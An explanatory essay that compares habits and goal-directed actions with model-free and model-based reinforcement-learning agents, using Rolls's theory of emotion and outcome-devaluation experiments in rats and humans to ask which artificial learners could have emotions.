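# Habit and goal-directed control as a test for emotion in reinforcement-learning agents

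## What are habits and goal-directed actions, and what are model-free and model-based agents?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Psychologists studied this kind of learning in animals long before engineers programmed it. They divide the resulting behaviour into goal-directed actions, which an animal takes to get an outcome it values now, and habits, which a familiar situation triggers whatever the outcome is worth. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit while a goal controls behaviour, and says that emotion is typically much weaker once the behaviour has become a habit. If emotion belongs to goal-directed action and not to habit, which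 artificial learners could have it?

The question draws on two fields that use many of the same words, such as "reward", "goal" and "action", but not always with the same meanings.

### Instrumental and Pavlovian learning

A reinforcer is a stimulus that changes how often an animal makes an action when the delivery, omission or termination of the stimulus depends on that action. Food that arrives after a lever press is a reinforcer if the animal then presses more. An electric shock that stops when the animal presses is also a reinforcer, because this too makes the animal press more. Rolls defines rewards as reinforcers that an animal will work for, and punishers as reinforcers that it will escape or avoid. Some reinforcers, such as pain or the taste of food to a hungry animal, need no learning. Rolls calls these primary and thinks there may be about a hundred, each with its own genetic basis.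 Other stimuli become reinforcers by association, as the sight of a food does once the animal has tasted it.

In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on the animal's action. For example, a rat gets a food pellet only if it presses a lever. In Pavlovian learning, the outcome arrives whatever the animal does. Pavlov's dog hears a bell and then gets food whether or not it salivates, and after several pairings it salivates at the bell alone. The dog has learned that the bell predicts food, but not how to get food.

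An observer can't easily tell why a rat runs through a maze towards food. The rat may run because running gets it to the food, or it may approach whatever predicts food, a Pavlovian response that would occur even if running made no difference. In their review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) give this ambiguity as one reason why experimenters studying goal-directed action turned from mazes to tasks such as lever pressing.

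### Habit and goal-directed action

An animal can learn different things through instrumental learning. In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists held that reward strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response. If a rat turns left at a junction and finds food, the junction becomes a little more likely to trigger a left turn the next time. Edward Tolman argued instead that rats learn a map of the maze and use it to find their way. His side cited latent learning, in which rats that had explored a maze with no food in it later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze, although there had been no reward during their exploration to strengthen any connection.

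Later researchers defined both ideas more strictly. A habit, or stimulus-response control, is a response that a stimulus triggers because of past reinforcement or repetition, whatever the response's outcome is worth now. A goal-directed action, or action-outcome control, is one that the animal makes because it expects the action to bring an outcome it currently values. Dolan and Dayan split this definition into two conditions: the behaviour must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice.

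Goal-directed actions depend on what an outcome is worth at the moment of choice, and that worth can change. In an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. The experimenters later deprived the rats of salt and let them press the lever again, without giving them either liquid. The rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed harder than those that had worked for water. They had learned about the salt before they needed it, and that knowledge affected how hard they worked once they did.

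People also act both by habit and by planning. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) gives the example of someone who drives home from work by the same route every day without thinking about it. One day, their partner asks them to buy toilet paper. If they drive by habit, they will arrive home without it. To buy it, they have to remember the errand and use a mental map of the area to plan a route past the shop. Planning is more accurate than habit but takes more time and attention.

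On an ordinary day, a habitual drive home looks the same as a goal-directed one, and the same is true of a lever press. To tell them apart, psychologists make the outcome worthless and check whether the behaviour stops, a procedure called outcome devaluation. The result can change over time for the same animal, because goal-directed actions tend to become habits with long practice.

### The parts of a reinforcement-learning agent

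Reinforcement learning describes this kind of situation mathematically. At each step the agent is in a state, which is the information it has about its circumstances, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard or the image on a screen. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which can assign each state a single action or give each possible action a probability. The aim of learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

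Reward here means a number. A psychologist would call a drop of sucrose the reward, but an engineer would call the sucrose an outcome and the number assigned to it, say 1, the reward. The number can change while the sucrose stays the same. Dolan and Dayan, who use the term "utilities", give the example of water, which is worth more to a thirsty subject.

Value is the total future reward that an agent expects from a state or an action. An action that earns nothing by itself can therefore have a high value if it leads to a state from which reward follows. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next step, 0.9 a step later, and 0.81 a step after that. The value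 is the average of these discounted totals over everything that might happen. V(s) is the value of a state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s.

The last term is the prediction error, the difference between the reward or value the agent received and what it expected. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

Engineers often call such agents goal-directed because they all learn to maximize reward. Psychologists use the term more narrowly. An agent can collect a lot of reward purely out of habit, and we can only tell whether it does by looking at how it chooses its actions.

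### Model-free and model-based agents

The main division among reinforcement-learning agents is between those that have a model of their environment and those that don't. "Model" here means the agent's internal representation of which states follow which actions and what reward they bring. It does not mean a neural network, as it does in "language model", so even a very large network can be a model-free agent.

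A model-free agent learns values or a policy from experienced reward and chooses without predicting what its actions will lead to. One of the simplest learning rules is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[G − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means that the agent replaces the stored value on the left with the result on the right. G is the total reward from the action to the end of the episode, which is one run of the task. The bracket is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update. Suppose the agent has stored a value of 4 for a move in a game, makes the move and ends the game with 6 points, and α is 0.5. The error is 2, the agent adds half of it, and the stored value becomes 5. The next time the agent is in that state, it looks up the stored values of the available moves and takes the move with the highest value, except when it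 tries another move to explore.

The stored number doesn't record which states came after the move or where the points came from. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) describe this kind of memory as a look-up table in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. Consulting the table takes very little computation, but this method uses experience inefficiently, so the agent needs a lot of practice before the numbers are reliable.

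The rule above can be applied only after the episode is over. Q-learning, which Carvalho and colleagues treat as the canonical model-free algorithm of its type, makes a correction after every step. It replaces G with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The best-known system of this kind is probably DeepMind's DQN, which in 2015 learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score, using a neural network instead of a table. Some other model-free agents store no values. They adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable after a good result and less probable after a bad one.

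A model-based agent predicts the consequences of its actions and computes their value when it chooses. For a decision with a single step the computation is a weighted sum:

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × current reward of that outcome

The sum runs over all the action's possible outcomes. P(outcome | action) is the probability that the action leads to a given outcome, and an agent can learn it just by observing which outcomes follow the action, as Tolman's rats did in the empty maze. The current reward is what the outcome is worth when the agent makes the choice. Kool and colleagues discuss a task in which players choose a spaceship that flies to one planet on 70% of trips and to another on the remaining 30%. If a stop on the usual planet is currently worth 0.6 to the player and a stop on the other is worth 0.3, the spaceship has a value of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. The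 agent doesn't need to store this value because it can calculate a new one at the next choice.

When a task has several steps, the agent adds the reward of each outcome to the discounted value of whatever can follow it, and works through a branching tree of possible futures. The tree grows quickly, so two options at each of ten steps make 1,024 sequences. Programs limit the search by starting from the current state and following only the more promising branches. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves this way. Its model was the rules of Go, which let it work out the position any move would produce.

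AlphaGo could not search every line of play to the end of the game, so it also had a network that estimated how good a position was. It therefore used stored values as well as a model. Such combinations are common, so Dolan and Dayan describe model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum.

Carvalho and colleagues report that model-based methods have worked well in games such as Go and chess, but less well in a wider range of problems, including video games, where a good model is hard to learn and planning is difficult. They write that much modern work has therefore concentrated on model-free methods. If Rolls's account denied emotion to model-free agents, it would deny it to a large part of what the field has built.

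Whether it does exclude them depends on a 2005 proposal by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan that habit in animals is model-free learning and goal-directed action is model-based. Kool and colleagues call this pairing a central tenet of modern reinforcement-learning theory. But it began as a claim about brains, and a model-free program does not necessarily have habits in the psychologist's sense.

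### A box with two levers

A small example helps compare the two kinds of agent. An agent is in a box with two levers, L and R. Pressing L always leads to chamber A, which contains sucrose, and pressing R always leads to chamber B, which contains a food pellet. The agent presses one lever, receives what is in the chamber and returns to the start.

| Lever | Leads to | Outcome | Current reward |
|---|---|---|---|
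| L | chamber A | sucrose | 1 |
| R | chamber B | pellet | 0.5 |

Each press is a complete episode, so G is the reward in the chamber. Each lever always leads to the same chamber, so every probability is 1 or 0, and the model-based sum for each lever has only one term with a nonzero probability.

Gershman and colleagues gave human volunteers a task with the same first step. The volunteers chose between two images on a black screen, one of which always led to a green screen and the other to a blue one. They made 20 choices, with no money at stake, to learn which image led where. A model-based agent would retain the same kind of knowledge about the box, namely that L leads to A, A contains sucrose, and sucrose is currently worth 1. A model-free agent that learns by the rule above retains one number for each lever and has no record of the chambers or what they contain.

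## Why does Rolls tie emotion to goal-directed action and not to habit?

In the box with two levers, an animal might press L because it wants the sucrose in chamber A, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger a press. According to Rolls, only the press for sucrose needs an intervening state between stimulus and action that represents what the goal is worth, and he identifies emotion with this state. He argues that it lets an animal learn that something is good or bad and then find any action that will obtain or avoid it. A habit doesn't need this state because it links a stimulus directly to one response.

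Rolls's claim about habit is mainly about what controls behaviour. He thinks the emotional states behind goal-directed action need not be conscious. He has a separate theory of feelings, which links them to the ability to think about one's own plans and correct them. He presents that theory as a hypothesis and says that nobody should draw practical conclusions from it.

### The states that reinforcers elicit

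The definition covers the arrival, omission and termination of rewards and punishers, and each of these events goes with a different family of emotions. Rolls sorted emotions this way in *A Theory of Emotion, and its Application to Understanding the Neural Basis* (1990), and he keeps the scheme in the 2025 review.

| Event | Typical emotions |
|---|---|
| A reward arrives | pleasure, elation |
| A punisher arrives | apprehension, fear |
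| An expected reward fails to arrive, or a reward stops | frustration or anger if the animal can act, sadness if it can't |
| An expected punisher fails to arrive, or a punisher stops | relief |

A stronger reinforcer produces a stronger emotion, so apprehension becomes fear and then terror. The emotion also depends on which reinforcer is at stake, since missing out on ice cream feels different from missing out on a friendly touch. One stimulus can be associated with both a reward and a punisher, which is how Rolls explains conflict and guilt. In 1990 Rolls compared an emotional stimulus to a key that looks up the particular reinforcer that once came with it. The model-free agent in the box stores less, because its number for L would be the same for sucrose as for anything else worth 1.

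### Learning what is good and learning what to do

Emotional learning has two stages in Rolls's account. In the first, stimulus–reward learning, an animal associates one stimulus with another, such as the sight of a food with its taste. This can take a single trial. If a monkey puts a new object in its mouth and finds it sweet, it will reach for the object the next time. If the object later tastes of salt, the monkey will stop reaching and may push it away. Once the animal has learned to associate the sight of a food with its taste, seeing the food produces an emotional state, perhaps pleasure, which makes the animal willing to work for it. Rolls locates stimulus–reward learning mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes.

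In action–outcome learning, the animal learns how to get what it now wants. For a person, the action might be picking a fruit, paying in a shop or travelling to see a friend. This learning can be much slower because the animal may have to try several actions before one works, although it can reuse an action it learned for another reward. Rolls assigns this learning to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

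Between the two stages, the animal has a goal but no action yet. Much of the case for an intervening state comes from this gap. In 1990 Rolls explained it with the Miller–Mowrer theory of avoidance learning. An animal that hears a tone before a shock comes to fear the tone, then learns a response that ends it, such as jumping left. If a barrier later blocks the jump, the animal is still afraid when the tone sounds, and the fear drives it to look for another way out. An animal that had learned only to jump left at the tone would have to take more shocks until it found a new response by trial and error, and in the wild it might not survive a second injury.

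In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, a reply to commentators on his book of the same name, Rolls (2015) notes that an animal may need time to choose and carry out an action, and that the stimulus may be gone by then. The emotional state therefore has to last until the animal has acted. It also has to keep the animal working towards the goal when an expected reward fails to arrive, and may need to last for minutes.

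*Emotion and decision-making explained* (Rolls, 2014), a précis of the same book, also argues from evolution that genes can influence behaviour more efficiently by specifying goals than by specifying responses. A chick's inborn tendency to peck at small grains works well enough for grains, but building in a separate response for every useful stimulus would take a lot of genetic information and leave the animal inflexible. If genes instead make sweet tastes rewarding, the animal can learn whatever action obtains something sweet where it lives.

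These arguments explain why an animal that learns new actions needs to represent what its goals are worth, but they don't by themselves show that this representation should be called "emotion". Rolls supports that claim partly by how well his scheme covers the emotions that people name, and partly with evidence from the human brain. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex reduces people's emotional feelings, and activity in its middle part increases with how pleasant people find a smell, a flavour or a touch.

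### Responses that need no goal

Some behaviour does not require a representation of a goal. The simplest case is a taxis, a fixed movement towards or away from a stimulus. *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, moves towards light because natural selection has linked its light receptors to its means of movement. Reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from something painful, also link a stimulus to a fixed response, as does freezing at a threat.

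Pavlovian responses involve learning, but Rolls argues that they need no intervening state either. Pavlov's bell can produce salivation through a direct link, and the dog has no action to choose. Rolls uses this argument to criticise a large body of research that took conditioned freezing and heart-rate changes, often in rats, as a model of emotion. That research made the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, look like the centre of emotion. But Rolls points out that people with amygdala damage can lose some conditioned responses while most of their emotional behaviour and feelings hardly change.

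Rolls separates rewarded behaviour from a taxis by asking whether the animal can learn an arbitrary action to get the stimulus. If an experimenter can train a rat to raise its tail for food, and can equally well train it to lower its tail, then no built-in connection between food and tail movement can explain what the rat does. Rolls uses "reward" only where an animal can learn arbitrary actions in this way, and he calls an animal motivated only when it performs such an action to obtain a goal.

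The tail test rules out taxes and reflexes, but it doesn't rule out habits. A rat that has raised its tail for food thousands of times may go on raising it whenever the cue appears, whether or not it still wants the food. The movement was arbitrary when the rat learned it but is now automatic. So Rolls also needs outcome devaluation. A rat that has eaten its fill of the food should ignore the cue, unless the movement has become a habit.

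Habit is therefore the difficult case for Rolls's account, because a habit usually develops from goal-directed behaviour, whereas a taxis never involved a goal.

### Five levels of control

Rolls arranges the routes from stimulus to behaviour in five levels.

| Level | Behaviour | Main route in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reflexes, such as withdrawing a limb from something painful | Spinal cord and brainstem |
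| 2 | Learned bodily responses, such as a change in heart rate, and some learned approach | Amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex |
| 3 | Stimulus–response habits | From the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain |
| 4 | Goal-directed action | From the orbitofrontal cortex to the anterior cingulate cortex |
| 5 | Plans with several steps of reasoning | From the orbitofrontal cortex to language and reasoning systems |

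The higher levels evolved later and the lower ones still work, so a single event can engage several of them. Emotion belongs mainly to level 4. Rolls now thinks that his definition of emotion could be met without level 5, which allows an animal to reason about its emotional states and sometimes override them. A person might decide, for example, to have no children and devote their life to music.

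Rolls places habit directly below goal-directed action, and both routes start in the orbitofrontal cortex, where he says the brain represents reward value and emotion. This wiring would allow a stimulus to trigger a habit and evoke an emotional state at the same time, but the emotional state would not produce the response. For example, someone driving home by habit may be glad to see their own street, but the gladness plays no part in how they steer.

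### How the wording changed

Rolls did not always exclude habits. In 1990 he defined emotions as states produced by instrumental reinforcing stimuli, then narrowed the definition by saying what usually triggers these states and what functions they have. He set no condition about whether a goal or a habit controls the behaviour, and mentioned stimulus–response learning only as the less flexible way to avoid a shock. Rolls recalls in the 2025 review that his 1999 book *The Brain and Emotion* and his 2000 précis of it also defined emotions as states elicited by instrumental reinforcers.

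By 2014 Rolls had added habits to his account as a contrast to goal-directed behaviour. He wrote that a goal must exist to direct behaviour "independently of pre-specified responses or habits", and he listed the emotional, goal-related system separately from the habit system.

In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, Rolls (2018) wrote that an animal may perform a habit "almost automatically, without much emotion", and that habits are therefore "not central" to his definition. He built the definition around goal-directed behaviour partly because, in his view, the evolutionary advantage of emotion is clearest there. That is a reason to study goal-directed behaviour first, but it leaves open whether emotion also occurs in other behaviour.

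In his 2025 review, Rolls lists the distinction between goal-directed action and habit first among the points he has developed further. He says emotions are "typically much weaker" once behaviour has become a well-learned habit. He also says the definition of emotion needs to refer to states elicited while the goal controls behaviour, not while an animal is using an established habit. In the abstract he is more cautious, writing only that emotional states "may be less involved" in habits.

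### No emotion, less emotion, or no need of emotion

These statements support three different claims about habit.

The strictest claim is that habits involve no emotion. This follows from the 2025 wording of Rolls's definition, which excludes any state that accompanies an established habit, whatever that state is like. No measurement could refute the claim, because it is only about how to use the word "emotion".

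Most of the statements in the 2025 review fit a weaker claim, that habits involve less emotion. Rolls writes that a stimulus may elicit "very little emotion" once behaviour is automatic, and that an animal can avoid something unpleasant by habit with very little sign of an emotional state. This is an empirical claim about degree, and it fits poorly with the strict definition because it allows some emotion during a habit.

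The remaining claim is that habits don't need emotion, because the stimulus can produce the response directly. Of the three claims, the arguments about blocked jumps and delays support only this one. They show what an intervening state is useful for, and a habit can work without that state. But brains may well produce states that a particular response doesn't use, and the shared starting point of levels 3 and 4 gives some reason to expect this. To conclude that emotion is absent from habits, Rolls would also have to claim that the brain stops producing the emotional state once the response no longer depends on it.

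Rolls offers little evidence for that step. He cites the animal-learning psychologist Anthony Dickinson for the effect of long training on devaluation, but at that point he cites nothing for the claim that people and animals perform habits with few signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate. Elsewhere in the same review, he warns against inferring felt emotion from bodily responses, because people with amygdala damage can show changes in those responses with little change in what they feel. By that standard, a steady heart rate during a habit is weak evidence that emotion has disappeared.

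The most defensible version of Rolls's position probably combines the two weaker claims, that habits don't need an intervening emotional state and that less emotion usually accompanies them. Excluding habits from the definition then picks out the central cases of emotion, much as he described it in 2018.

### Motivation before the outcome, emotion after it

So far the intervening state has come between a stimulus and an action. Later in the 2025 review, Rolls complicates this by distinguishing motivation from emotion. Motivation is the state of an animal that anticipates a reinforcer and is working for it, and emotion is the state that follows when the reinforcer has arrived or failed to arrive. In 1990 Rolls had distinguished the two by what triggers them. Emotions normally began with something outside the body, such as a noise associated with pain, and motivational states with something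 inside it, such as low blood sugar. By 2014 Rolls was already distinguishing them by whether the state came before or after the outcome.

His example is a gamble with a 0.5 probability of fruit juice. The juice is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. When the offer appears, its expected value is the probability times the value of the outcome:

0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The motivational state at that moment also has a value of 0.5. Afterwards the emotional state has a value of 1 if the juice arrives and 0 if it doesn't. These are the values of the outcomes, whereas the prediction errors would be +0.5 and −0.5. The 0 is hard to reconcile with the table of emotions, where missing an expected reward produces frustration or sadness. Frustration depends on what the animal expected, but a value of 0 would apply equally to an animal that had never expected juice.

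The line between the two states is also less sharp than the example suggests, because the reinforcer that arrives may be learned. Rolls describes seeing a person whom we associate with rewards. The sight makes us happy, which is an emotion, and makes us want to travel to meet the person, which is a motivation. The same state can count as emotion with respect to the sight and as motivation with respect to the meeting, so Rolls can call the intervening state emotional in one part of the review and motivational in another.

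Rolls says the hallmark of motivated behaviour is that an animal stops working for a goal the first time it meets the stimulus after the goal has lost its value. He does not call this the hallmark of emotion, so using devaluation as a test for emotion also requires his proposal that the same rewards and punishers serve both motivation and emotion, as goals before the outcome and as sources of emotion after it. He thinks this arrangement is efficient because genes then have to specify only one set of reinforcers.

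An animal that fails the test is harder to interpret, because a hungry rat that presses a lever by habit still gets its pellet. If emotion is the state that follows when a reinforcer arrives, the rat could enjoy that pellet as much as one it had worked for deliberately. The argument that habit lacks emotion is therefore strongest for the state the lever evokes before the press, and in the later terminology that state is at least partly motivation.

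Rolls draws a similar lesson about wanting and liking. Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and others have argued that an animal can want something without liking it. A rat that keeps working for a food after eating its fill might look like an example, but Rolls replies that the rat may be acting from habit, without guidance from reward or liking, so its behaviour needn't show wanting. If so, a habitual lever press is poor evidence for or against the animal being in an emotional state.

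### What Rolls means by "model-based"

When Rolls first calls his theory model-based, he explains that the emotion system makes predictions and corrects the errors in them. This reason does not establish that emotion requires a model-based agent, though a reader who knows reinforcement learning could easily take it that way. The description fits Q-learning equally well, which is model-free. Rolls himself assigns this kind of correction to habit. He says that dopamine neurons provide an error signal to the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, and that this signal slowly trains stimulus–response links.

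Rolls's stronger evidence is how quickly primates reverse a choice. An experimenter shows a monkey two images, A and B, and rewards it only for choosing A. Once the monkey has learned this, the experimenter switches the reward to B. The monkey changes to B as soon as choosing A goes unrewarded. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond when an expected reward fails to arrive, and Rolls suggested in 2014 that they help switch the rule the animal is following.

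Stored values alone would not produce this immediate switch. Suppose a model-free agent has stored 1 for A and 0 for B, and its learning rate is 0.5. One unrewarded choice of A lowers its value to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.25, which is still above B's 0. Even a learning rate of 1 would only bring A level with B, and the agent would have no reason to prefer B, which has not yet been rewarded. To choose B at once, the monkey needs to know that when one image stops being rewarded, the other starts.

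This is a model in a narrow sense. It represents how rewards are arranged across stimuli, whereas the model in a reinforcement-learning agent also represents what the agent's actions lead to. In Rolls's theory, the nearest counterpart to this knowledge about actions is action–outcome learning in the anterior cingulate cortex, but he applies the term "model" to the orbitofrontal cortex. Fast reversal doesn't prove that an agent has a model. If an agent's state included its last choice and the result, it could learn through model-free training to switch after every unrewarded choice.

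Rolls also does not seem to treat reversal after one unrewarded trial as a condition for having emotions. He thinks rodents may be unable to do it, yet he uses a rat to illustrate an action performed for a goal. Such reversal is better read as a feature of emotion in primates, where he thinks it helps in social situations.

Rolls does not apply the theory to machines. The 2025 review does not discuss robots or artificial agents. In the 2014 précis, he mentions digital computers only to contrast their logical calculations with the comparisons of similarity by which, he thinks, the human brain mainly works. His definitions of reward and punisher refer to animals, so applying them to an artificial learner extends them to a case he does not consider in these works.

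## How does outcome devaluation tell a habit from a goal-directed action?

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of an outcome without giving the animal any new experience of the action that earned it. In the box with two levers, an experimenter could make the sucrose in chamber A nauseating to the animal without involving the levers, then let it press again. If the press was goal-directed, made to get sucrose, the animal now has a reason to stop. If it was a habit triggered by the sight of L, the animal has learned nothing about L and should press as before.

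Anyone who uses Rolls's account to decide which behaviour involves emotion needs to know when this test gives the wrong answer.

### Training, devaluation and test

In the standard experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter rewards only some presses, partly because the later test gives no pellets. A rat used to a pellet for every press would stop too soon in that test to give a useful measurement, as Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (2022).

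The experimenter then devalues the pellets. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a method in which the rat eats pellets that it hasn't worked for and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After this it rejects the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it is ill just as often but still likes the food. The rat doesn't press the lever at this stage, because if it fell ill after pressing, it might come to dislike the lever itself, and a later drop in pressing wouldn't show that it expected pellets.

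The other common method is to let the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test. A full rat may press less for any food, so experimenters compare it with rats that have filled up on something else. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) that reducing hunger alone had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry, which is an example of incentive learning.

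Finally, the rat goes back to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing brings no pellets. Researchers withhold the pellets because a rat with a habit would otherwise press, get a pellet it now finds disgusting, and become less likely to press again, as the bad result weakened the link between lever and press. After a few minutes it would look like a rat that had stopped because it didn't want the pellets. Without pellets, the rat can't learn from pressing that the result is now bad. It can know that pressing is pointless only by combining two things it learned at different times, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting. All rats slow down when pellets stop coming, so the evidence is how much less the devalued group presses than the control group.

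Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported this effect in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then paired one of the two foods with illness. In the extinction test, rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill and had stopped liking one of the foods, so the difference must have come from knowing which food the lever produced.

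### Contingency degradation

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of the outcome without changing its connection to the action. In contingency degradation, the pellets keep their value, but the experimenter starts delivering them whether or not the rat presses the lever.

Suppose that a press brings a pellet with a probability of 0.05 in any given second, and that a second without a press never brings one. Pressing then adds 0.05 to the rat's chance of a pellet. If the experimenter begins to deliver pellets with the same probability in seconds without a press, pressing adds

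0.05 − 0.05 = 0

A rat that presses to get pellets should slow down, because it can now get just as many by doing nothing, while a rat that presses by habit should keep pressing, since food still sometimes follows a press.

Watson and colleagues describe insensitivity to outcome devaluation and contingency degradation as the two hallmarks of habit, although most researchers use only devaluation. Contingency degradation tests whether the animal knows what its action causes, while devaluation also tests whether it uses that knowledge together with the outcome's current value. Devaluation is also easier to interpret, because in contingency degradation the rat keeps receiving pellets and can learn from them during the test.

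### How much training makes a habit?

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. In the 100-press group, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than controls in the extinction test. In the 500-press group, they pressed about as much as controls. Researchers have since treated this effect of overtraining as the characteristic sign of habit.

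The number of presses only partly explains why an action becomes a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that actions become habits when the animal stops experiencing a correlation between how fast it works and how much it earns. This correlation depends on the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule, a pellet arrives after a certain number of presses. If the number is 20, a rat that presses 10 times a minute earns 30 pellets an hour, and a rat that presses 40 times a minute earns 120. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a delay and the next press collects it. If the delay averages 30 seconds and the rats press at random moments, a rat that presses 10 times a minute earns about 100 pellets an hour, and a rat that presses 40 times a minute earns only about 114.

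Rats form habits faster on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats on ratio schedules stayed goal-directed despite overtraining, and that this control appeared to grow over time. According to Watson and colleagues' review, rats that learn two actions for two different outcomes don't form habits in these experiments. This makes the results harder to apply to people, who form many habits despite having many choices.

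Bouton describes experiments in which rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Rats that press freely for long sessions can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Rats trained with the tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, apparently because only half of the tones brought a pellet. When every tone brought at least one pellet and the total number of rewarded presses stayed the same, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once its result is predictable, and that behaviour becomes habitual when attention falls. He doubts that existing reinforcement-learning theories can explain this result.

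These findings make it risky to infer habit from long practice alone. Two rats that have pressed a lever the same number of times can still differ in whether they press it to get the pellet.

### Can a habit become goal-directed again?

Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, trained rats for a long time to press a lever for either grain or sucrose pellets. Half of the rats then had a single session in which the lever unexpectedly produced the other kind of pellet. The experimenters devalued the original pellet by pairing it with illness and tested all the rats in extinction. The rats that had not had the unexpected session kept pressing, as expected from a habit, but the others pressed less.

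A surprise unrelated to the lever had the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers gave overtrained rats an unexpected meal of a different food in their home cage just before the test. These rats pressed less for the devalued pellet, while rats that didn't get the meal kept pressing out of habit.

The unexpected meal can't have taught the rats anything about the lever or the original pellet. They must already have known that the lever produced the pellet, although this knowledge hadn't affected their pressing. Experiments on context support the same conclusion. Bouton reports that a habit learned in one box became goal-directed again when the rats met the same lever in a different box, while a goal-directed action stayed goal-directed after the same change. He compares habit learning to extinction, which suppresses earlier learning in a particular place without erasing it.

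The test therefore shows only what controls the behaviour when the animal is tested, and the same animal can give different results at different times. If Rolls is right about habit and emotion, the emotional state that guides the action should return along with goal-directed control. A single failed test would then be weak evidence that an animal, or any other agent, is incapable of emotion.

### Overtraining in people

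For years, the only laboratory evidence that overtraining produces habits in people came from a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn M&Ms and corn chips, with a different abstract image signalling each food. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 trained for three. Everyone then ate one of the foods until they no longer found it pleasant. In the extinction test, the one-day group pressed less for that food, while the three-day group kept pressing.

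De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect in five experiments.

| Experiment | People | Task | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| 1B | 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
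| 2 | 43 | Press a key to win pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Instructions warned that some coins now cost points |
| 3A | 64 | Press keys for M&Ms and corn chips | 1 day or 3 days | People ate their fill of one food |
| 3B | 51 | Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 1 day or 3 days | People ate their fill of one food |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome than for the one that kept its value, and longer training did not reliably change this. The closest result to a training effect was in Experiment 1B, where people with 48 trials per signal differed slightly from those with 4. People with 96 trials did not, so the difference didn't grow with practice.

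Experiments 3A and 3B copied the 2009 study closely. In 3A, the three-day group made about 8,600 presses in training and the one-day group about 1,900. During the test, the one-day group sped up by 0.42 presses a second for the food they still wanted and slowed by 0.24 for the food they had filled up on, a gap of 0.66. The gap in the three-day group was 0.84, so this group was, if anything, more sensitive to the change in the food's value. In 3B the gaps were 1.41 and 1.39. For Experiments 2, 3A and 3B, the data were about four times as likely if overtraining had no effect on sensitivity as if it did.

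De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons for their results. The scanner in the original study was noisy and perhaps stressful, and stress may favour habit. People in the new experiments also heard every day that they needn't keep pressing for food they didn't want, whereas people in the original heard it only on the first day. That was the day of the test for the one-day group but two days before the test for the three-day group, so the original effect could have come from the three-day group's fading memory of the instruction. The training may also have been too short, since a diary study of everyday behaviour found that a new habit took 66 days on average to form.

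Two later attempts are evidence against both the scanner explanation and the idea that de Wit and colleagues were unlucky. Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) ran the food task in several laboratories and also found that people cut their responses to the devalued food by similar amounts after short and long training. Rani Gera and colleagues again tested people in a scanner and got almost the same result.

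Pool and colleagues then looked at individual participants. About a third pressed much less for the devalued food, and this drop was large enough to make the whole sample look goal-directed. The other two thirds pressed about equally for both foods. The researchers suggested that one day of training had already given most people a habit, so two more days could add little. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and they can't tell from their data whether these people had formed a habit in a day or pressed for some other reason.

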